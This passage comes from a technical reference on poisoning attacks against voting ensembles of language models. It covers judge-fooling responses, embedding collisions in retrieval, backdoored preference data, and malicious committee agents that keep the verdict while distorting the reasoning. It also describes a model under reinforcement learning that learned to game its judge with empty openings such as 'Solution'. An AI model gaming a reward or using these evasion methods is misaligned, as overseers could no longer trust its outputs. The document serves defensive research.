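| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
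| The same, with added counterexamples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better. In the last two rows, training a small model on 160,000 judged responses removed most of the problem, and adding 20,000 empty openings labelled as wrong removed nearly all the rest. The final version agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. But the added examples resembled the test responses, so the result does not show how the retrained judge would handle a different kind of trick.

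Leaving the question out of the prompt also helped. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero, though on general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%. A clusterer can't always omit the question, because an answer such as "Paris" may mean nothing without it. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate from 67% to 51% for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion one.

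*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes the weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of checking the response, a tendency it describes as stronger in larger models. If that is right, the effect on a vote would be limited. A judge that works out "Everest" may match an empty response to an honest "Everest", but this would not lead it to match the empty response to "K2". The empty response would then join the correct group without linking it to another. Zhao and colleagues used only correct reference answers, so their results don't show whether a judge would also match an empty response to a wrong answer. They also did not test an empty response in the reference position, where a greedy clusterer would put it if it came first.

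### Writing through a trained model

In all of these experiments, the attacker wrote the text directly, whereas a data poisoner has to train a model to write it in reply to the right question.

Poisoning can change what a model writes. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger. Any gibberish counted as success, whereas a collision found by searching over words may need to be reproduced almost exactly. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) reports that, in tests of search engines, an older attack sometimes did worse than repeating the user's question, mainly because its chosen tokens changed when they were converted to text and back. Ben-Tov and Sharif's own attack held up better. A chat application retrieved a planted passage for 65% of questions, even though it cut its documents into chunks that often mixed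 the planted passages with ordinary text.

Short stock phrases are probably much easier to teach. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness in judges when a model they were training by reinforcement learning, with a judge's verdict as the reward, learned to exploit it without any attacker. The model's responses shrank to openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. Training can therefore produce text that fools a judge, although a poisoner would have to do it through examples instead of rewards.

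### Foreseeing the honest answers

A poisoner also has to know roughly what the honest answers will be in order to match them. Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments give some idea of how much this knowledge helps. They attacked nine embedding models with full access to the models' weights, but without access to the 8.8 million passages being searched. Each planted passage consisted of the attacker's message followed by text that pulled the passage's embedding towards those of the expected questions.

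| What the attacker knew | Passages planted | How often a planted passage reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | Always, and in first place, on all nine models |
| The topic, with sample questions | 10 | For more than half of new questions on six of the nine |
| Only a broad sample of questions | 100 | For 5% to 20% of new questions on most models |

The attack worked equally well against three newer models, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, when the attacker knew the exact question. Filtering by perplexity stopped the original attack, but versions designed for fluency or with shorter additions kept most of their success.

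Search rankings are an imperfect guide to clustering because a passage can reach the top ten just by being closer to the question than its competitors, whereas an answer joins a group only if it passes a fixed threshold. For known questions, the planted passages would still have passed most thresholds. With MiniLM, their average cosine similarity to the question was 0.97, compared with 0.02 for the attacker's message alone.

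In a vote, the honest answers take the place of the search questions. An attacker who can privately train copies of the honest members, which a certificate must assume is possible, is like the attacker in the first row. A more realistic poisoner might know that users will ask how to disinfect a kitchen surface, and could sample likely answers from the public base model. Answers to one question are probably more alike than different questions about one topic, so this attacker should do better than the second row suggests. A poisoner who cannot predict the question at all is much closer to the attacker in the third row.

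Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that embedding models differ widely in how easily an attacker can fool them. Models that compare embeddings by cosine similarity were harder to attack than those that use the dot product, which also gives longer vectors higher scores. Among the cosine models, those that spread unrelated texts evenly in all directions tended to be more resistant than those that crowded them together. A developer can check both properties before choosing a model for a clusterer.

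All of this evidence is about making texts match, which a merging attack requires. A splitting attack is harder. In the earlier eight-to-five vote, the poisoned answer had to match three honest answers but not four others with the same meaning. Neither the collision studies nor the tests of judges included such an attack. The attack would be impossible if all seven honest answers were worded identically, since a deterministic pairwise test returns the same result for identical pairs.

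### What practical poisoning has achieved

Ghitu and Wicker tested a practical attack that was far less powerful than the complete control that a certificate assumes. The poison made up about 10% of a preference dataset and was meant to get the model to mention immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured success as the increase in such mentions compared with a model trained on clean data.

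They compared a single model with an ensemble of 20 for every combination of three models, four targets and two temperatures, and the attack succeeded less often against the ensemble in all 24 comparisons. The success rates given earlier, 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against an ensemble, were the highest. The lowest were 1.3% and zero, respectively.

If the poison was spread evenly over the shards, about 10% of every member's data was poisoned, the same share as for the single model, so clean members outvoting corrupted ones may not explain the result. Voting can still suppress behaviour that each member shows only some of the time. If each of 20 members independently mentioned Tesla 30% of the time, more than half would do so at once only about 2% of the time.

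The members may also have learned the backdoor less well. To keep total training equal, Ghitu and Wicker gave the single model 5,000 training steps and each member 250. They did not test a single model with 250 steps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the vote.

The experiment also does not test a clusterer. The members voted on one token at a time, and the attacker wanted them to mention a name, not to write an answer that would disrupt how other answers were grouped.

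### An experiment on the whole chain

There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker poisons an ensemble's training data to fool its clusterer. The closest may be Xu and colleagues' work on committees of agents. Their attacks include reversing a claim's polarity, omitting evidence and inventing causes, but the malicious agents submit their text directly.

An experiment could separate the difficulty of fooling the clusterer from the difficulty of doing so through training data:

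1. Train an ensemble on clean shards, ask it several hundred open-ended questions, and record the answers, the groups and the margins.
2. Replace k answers directly with text written to split or merge groups, using full knowledge of the honest answers. This tests the clusterer alone.
3. Poison k shards instead, retrain those members and let them answer. Run this once with an attacker who knows the honest answers, once with one who knows only the questions, and once with one who knows only the topic.
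4. As a control, make k members simply vote for the runner-up.

The key result would be how often the winning meaning changes when the original margin was at least 2k + 1. This would never happen if the clusterer counted answers like labels, so every case would be a failure of the ordinary certificate. The experimenters should also record how often the user sees a malicious text from a group that wins honestly. They should train every member long enough that it would reliably learn a backdoor if it were the only model, to avoid the uncertainty in Ghitu and Wicker's comparison.

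If the attack worked in step 2 but not in step 3, having to act through training data would be a real obstacle for the poisoner, but a certificate could not rely on it. If the attack also failed in step 2, the experimenters would have found no text that fools the clusterer, but a better search might still find one.

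## Do honest answers differ from one another more than malicious answers differ from them?

An attacker may be able to get a malicious answer grouped with honest ones by writing an ordinary fluent sentence, without specially crafted text. Honest answers with the same meaning still vary, so the clustering threshold has to be loose enough to keep them together. If a malicious answer is closer to the honest answers than they are to one another, any threshold that loose will also group it with them.

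### An attack that leaves the verdict alone

The most detailed measurements come from the committees of AI agents that Xu and colleagues studied. In each committee, ten agents, at most two of them malicious, judge a claim about climate change. Each agent reads the same evidence and returns a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient"), a list of the evidence it relied on, and its reasoning in free text. The honest agents all use GPT-4o-mini with five different prompts, such as a sceptical one and a concise one.

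The program first counts the verdicts. It then searches the largest verdict group for at least five answers with similar embeddings, using a threshold of 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees). If it finds them, it issues a result, signed by at least five agents, that covers both the verdict and the reasoning. Otherwise it signs only the verdict, provided the verdict leads by at least one vote.

The attack targets the reasoning. A malicious agent gives the same verdict as the largest group of honest agents, so counting verdicts cannot stop the attack. The agent cites only real evidence, but it either changes the scope of the conclusion (for example, by widening the time span or strengthening a causal claim) or argues for the verdict in a way the evidence doesn't support. Half of the attacks also imitate the honest agents' vocabulary, sentence structure and length.

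In a pilot with 10 claims and 40 attacks, every answer with a changed scope got into the group whose reasoning the program compared, as did 70% to 80% of answers with replaced reasoning. All ten signed results contained poisoned reasoning, as they would have if the program had only counted verdicts.

Most of these attacks did some damage. A GPT-4o judge that didn't know who had written each answer rated how well the evidence supported it, on a scale up to 10. It gave 4 or less to 32% of the attacks and 2% of the honest answers. But it gave 8 or more to 20% of the attacks, so some of those that got through may have been nearly harmless. Nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

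### How far apart the answers were

Xu and colleagues measured each answer's angle from the centre of the honest answers. In the pilot, the median angle was 0.528 radians for the 80 honest answers and between 0.58 and 0.85 for each of the four kinds of attack. The 90th percentile for honest answers was 0.992, so a threshold that kept 90% of them would also admit more than half of the attacks of every kind. With all 50 claims, that threshold fell only slightly, to 0.94.

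Tightening the threshold from 0.85 to 0.45 in the pilot raised the share of attacks admitted from 85% to 100%. When the program no longer found enough similar answers, it fell back on the verdict count and signed for the whole verdict group. In a vote with no verdict to fall back on, the tighter threshold would split the honest answers instead.

These figures probably overstate the problem for voting. The 80 honest answers include those of all eight honest agents on each claim, whatever their verdict, and across all 50 claims the honest agents were unanimous only 40% of the time. An honest answer that disagrees with the rest should be far from the centre, and a clusterer should leave it out of the group. The five different prompts may also have widened the spread, whereas the members of a partition ensemble all receive the same prompt. But those members train on separate, smaller datasets,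 which may make their answers more varied.

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, separated honest agents that agreed from those that disagreed. They measured the distance between messages in committees of agents as one minus cosine similarity. Across four attacks, honest agents that agreed were 0.11 apart on average, honest agents that disagreed were 0.15 to 0.24 apart, and honest and malicious agents were 0.16 to 0.24 apart. By this measure, honest answers with the same meaning differ less from one another than from malicious answers.

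The malicious agents were still hard to detect. Against the three attacks designed to stay close to honest messages, a detector based on embeddings scored only 0.50 to 0.62, where guessing would score roughly 0.5. An average gap is of little use if the two sets of distances overlap. These attackers also argued for a different answer, which should make them easier to tell apart than attackers who keep the verdict. Neither study compares honest and malicious answers that share the same verdict, which is the comparison that matters for a vote over meanings.

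### Spread without an attacker

Research on whether language models all write alike has measured the same kind of spread on much more varied questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined answers from 43 of its models and looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

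Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The share of these pairs with a similarity above 0.8 was 20% when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 32% when a clustering program sorted them by embedding. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, almost exactly the threshold that Xu and colleagues used, though angles from different embedding models are only roughly comparable. At that threshold, a clusterer would treat a fifth to a third of these pairs as matching even without an attack.

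A looser threshold would accept even more answers, and a tighter one would soon separate answers from the same model. In a further test with 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model to the same prompt. Some of those answers expressed different ideas, so we can't tell from this average how many honest votes a tighter threshold would lose.

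In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Honest answers may therefore be more alike in an ensemble whose members share a base model, like Ghitu and Wicker's, than in a committee of different models.

### Word overlap and the learned encoder

The encoder in these committees was a 442 MB model that Xu and colleagues had trained to separate honest text from poisoned text. They compared it with a much simpler test that only counts words and treats an answer as suspicious if it has a low overlap with the others. For each answer, a program lists the words that appear in more than half of the other answers. The overlap is the number of words the answer shares with this list, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. If the list has 20 words and the answer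 uses 15 of them plus 10 others, the overlap is 15/30, or 0.5.

The table gives each test's AUROC for telling attacks from honest answers. The figure in brackets is the share of attacks caught when the program rejects 5% of honest answers. The 50-claim rows cover 200 attacks and 400 honest answers, and the 10-claim row covers 40 attacks and 40 honest answers.

| Test | Claims | Scope changed | Scope changed, style imitated | Reasoning replaced | Reasoning replaced, style imitated |
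|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | 50 | 0.631 (0%) | 0.621 (2%) | 0.744 (6%) | 0.724 (8%) |
| Word overlap | 50 | 0.900 (38%) | 0.865 (40%) | 0.982 (80%) | 0.963 (68%) |
| Overlap in cited evidence | 50 | 0.565 (0%) | 0.569 (0%) | 0.614 (0%) | 0.552 (0%) |
| GPT-4o judge | 10 | 0.807 (30%) | 0.775 (10%) | 0.877 (40%) | 0.859 (50%) |

(The paper's closing sections still attribute the encoder and word-overlap results to ten claims. Catch rates such as 2% and 38% are possible with 50 attacks per column but not with ten.)

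Word overlap beat the encoder on every kind of attack. The encoder had scored 0.995 on an earlier set of poisoned texts, but those texts changed the verdict. Such encoders learn to respond to topic and stance rather than wording, and these attacks change a few important words while keeping the topic and stance the same.

Xu and colleagues found that the honest answers were too spread out for this encoder, and that the GPT-4o judge also rated some honest answers poorly. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that no filter based on meaning can work on free text from agents this varied. Word overlap caught 80% of one kind of attack while removing 5% of the honest answers, so honest answers are not more varied than malicious ones by every measure.

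Nobody has yet tried to beat the word-overlap test. "Bleach kills germs, ammonia does not" and "Ammonia kills germs, bleach does not" contain the same words, so the test can't distinguish them. Xu and colleagues suggest trying this kind of attack next. The test also penalises honest answers with unusual wording, such as "Sagarmatha" for Everest.

Word overlap is also not a fixed function of one answer, because the list of common words depends on the other answers. As with keyword counts, a certificate would have to cover every list the attacker could produce.

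The evidence is also narrow. All the claims come from one dataset about climate change, and GPT-4o-mini wrote both the honest and the malicious answers in the 50-claim comparison. A stronger attacker might imitate honest wording better, which would weaken the word-overlap test most. The malicious agents also submitted their text directly, so the experiments don't test whether a member can be trained to keep the right verdict and distort the argument, though that is probably easier than training it to produce an exact string of odd words.

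### A tighter output format

If honest answers are too varied, a developer can restrict what members may write. Xu and colleagues tested this on eight claims, with eight honest agents and two attackers in each of three formats. Distances are again measured in radians from the centre of the honest answers.

| Format | Honest median | Honest 90th percentile | Attack median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with up to 120 words of reasoning | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
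| Verdict with fixed fields and no prose | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Answer of up to six words | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

With short answers, the median distance of honest answers from the centre fell to about a twentieth of its free-text value, while the median for attacks hardly changed. In free text, the median attack was slightly closer to the centre than the 90th percentile of honest answers. With short answers, it was 0.25 radians farther out than that percentile, so a threshold could keep 90% of the honest answers and still exclude more than half of the attacks.

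The twentyfold figure applies only to the median. The 90th percentile, which determines how loose the threshold has to be, fell by about a third. The short format also changed the agents' task from judging the claim to answering a question taken from the evidence, so some of the improvement may come from asking a question with one obvious answer.

The fixed-field format is a fairer test because the agents still judged the claim but gave details such as the key quantity and scope in separate fields. The honest 90th percentile fell by only 8%. There were only 16 attacks per format, and they were cruder than those in the main study, so the small differences may not mean much.

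Forcing answers into a format also removes much of the reason for using free text. A six-word answer has no room for an explanation, a condition or a warning about ammonia. The short honest answers were so nearly identical that Xu and colleagues say comparing strings would have been enough, and the vote then goes back to counting fixed classes. Dividing each answer into fields keeps more of the content, and a program could hold a separate vote on each field, but the winning fields might combine into an answer that no member gave.

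Even a strict format doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds of discussion. With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 46.6% with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. The experiment tested negotiation, using two fairly small models. Ensemble members don't negotiate, so these results are weak evidence of how often their independent answers would match.

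### When the verdict count is already enough

Many free-text answers contain a part that a program can count, such as a yes or a no. Xu and colleagues prove that checking meaning adds nothing to the guarantee for that part, a result they call the containment lemma.

Suppose *n* agents vote, at most *f* of them are malicious, and *c* of the agents who gave the winning verdict also agree in meaning. If *c* is greater than (*n* + *f*)/2, most of the honest agents must support the winning verdict. At most *f* of the *c* agents are malicious, so more than (*n* − *f*)/2 of them are honest, while the other agents number fewer than (*n* − *f*)/2.

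The lemma shows that the verdict count alone would have given a guarantee in every such case:

1. All *c* agents gave the winning verdict, so it has at least *c* votes.
2. Any other verdict has at most *n* − *c* votes.
3. The winner's lead is therefore at least 2*c* − *n*, which is greater than *f*.
4. Removing the malicious votes can reduce that lead by at most *f*, so the winner is also ahead among the honest agents.

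With ten agents, two of them malicious, *c* has to be at least seven. The other verdicts then share at most three votes, so the winner leads by at least four, although a lead of three would be enough.

Agents can give the same verdict for different reasons. Under these strict conditions, the check on meaning covered 34% of the 50 claims, while the verdict count covered 72%. Using both together covered the same claims as the verdict count alone.

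A partition ensemble needs a larger margin. The lemma compares the result with what the honest agents alone would have chosen, so each malicious vote counts once, whereas under the margin rule each corrupted member counts twice. The same proof still works if *c* is greater than *n*/2 + k, because 2*c* − *n* is then greater than 2k. With 13 members and a budget of two, nine members have to agree in meaning, which already gives a margin of at least five. (This extension is original to this reference.)

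The lemma doesn't help when an answer contains nothing a program can count, because the groups of meanings are then the only votes. It also covers only the verdict, so a check on meaning could still help keep malicious reasoning away from the user, although the encoder failed at that task in the pilot.

Agreement in reasoning was not a sign that the verdict was right, either. When attackers wrote without seeing the honest answers, 37 signed results rested on similar reasoning, and ten of them contradicted the dataset's label. Another eight were signed on the verdict alone, and only one of those contradicted the label, though eight is too few for a firm comparison.

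### Winning through a tie

In the five-to-three vote described earlier, two malicious agents forced a tie, and their verdict, "support", won through the tie-breaking rule. The five honest agents on the losing side had chosen "insufficient", which was also the dataset's label. All five "support" answers were similar enough to pass the check on meaning, so the program signed the wrong verdict as one with agreed reasoning.

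The fault was in the order of the checks. The program was to look at the size of the lead only if the check on meaning failed, and here that check passed, so it never did. The attackers needed three votes to win outright but only two to force a tie. Xu and colleagues found this case in their own benchmark results, where nobody had tried to exploit the tie-breaking rule.

Their repair requires a minimum lead whether or not the reasoning agrees. The table shows how often the program still signed a result for the 50 claims.

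| Required lead | Attackers write without seeing the honest answers | Attackers see the honest answers first |
|---|---|---|
| None if the reasoning agrees, otherwise one vote (original) | 90% | 92% |
| One vote | 88% | 92% |
| Two votes | 86% | 84% |
| Three votes | 72% | 64% |

(The columns don't isolate the effect of seeing the honest answers, because the mix of attacks also differed.)

Xu and colleagues recommend requiring a lead of one vote, which prevents wins through ties with almost no downside but doesn't guarantee the right winner. If the honest agents split four, three and one, two malicious agents can join the three and win by five votes to four. No such case occurred in the 50 claims, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

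With two malicious agents, only a lead of three gives a full guarantee, and the program then withholds a result for 28% to 36% of the claims. That share depends on how often honest voters agree. In Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment, the members were unanimous or nearly so in at least half of the cases, and requiring a strict margin would not withhold any results in those cases.
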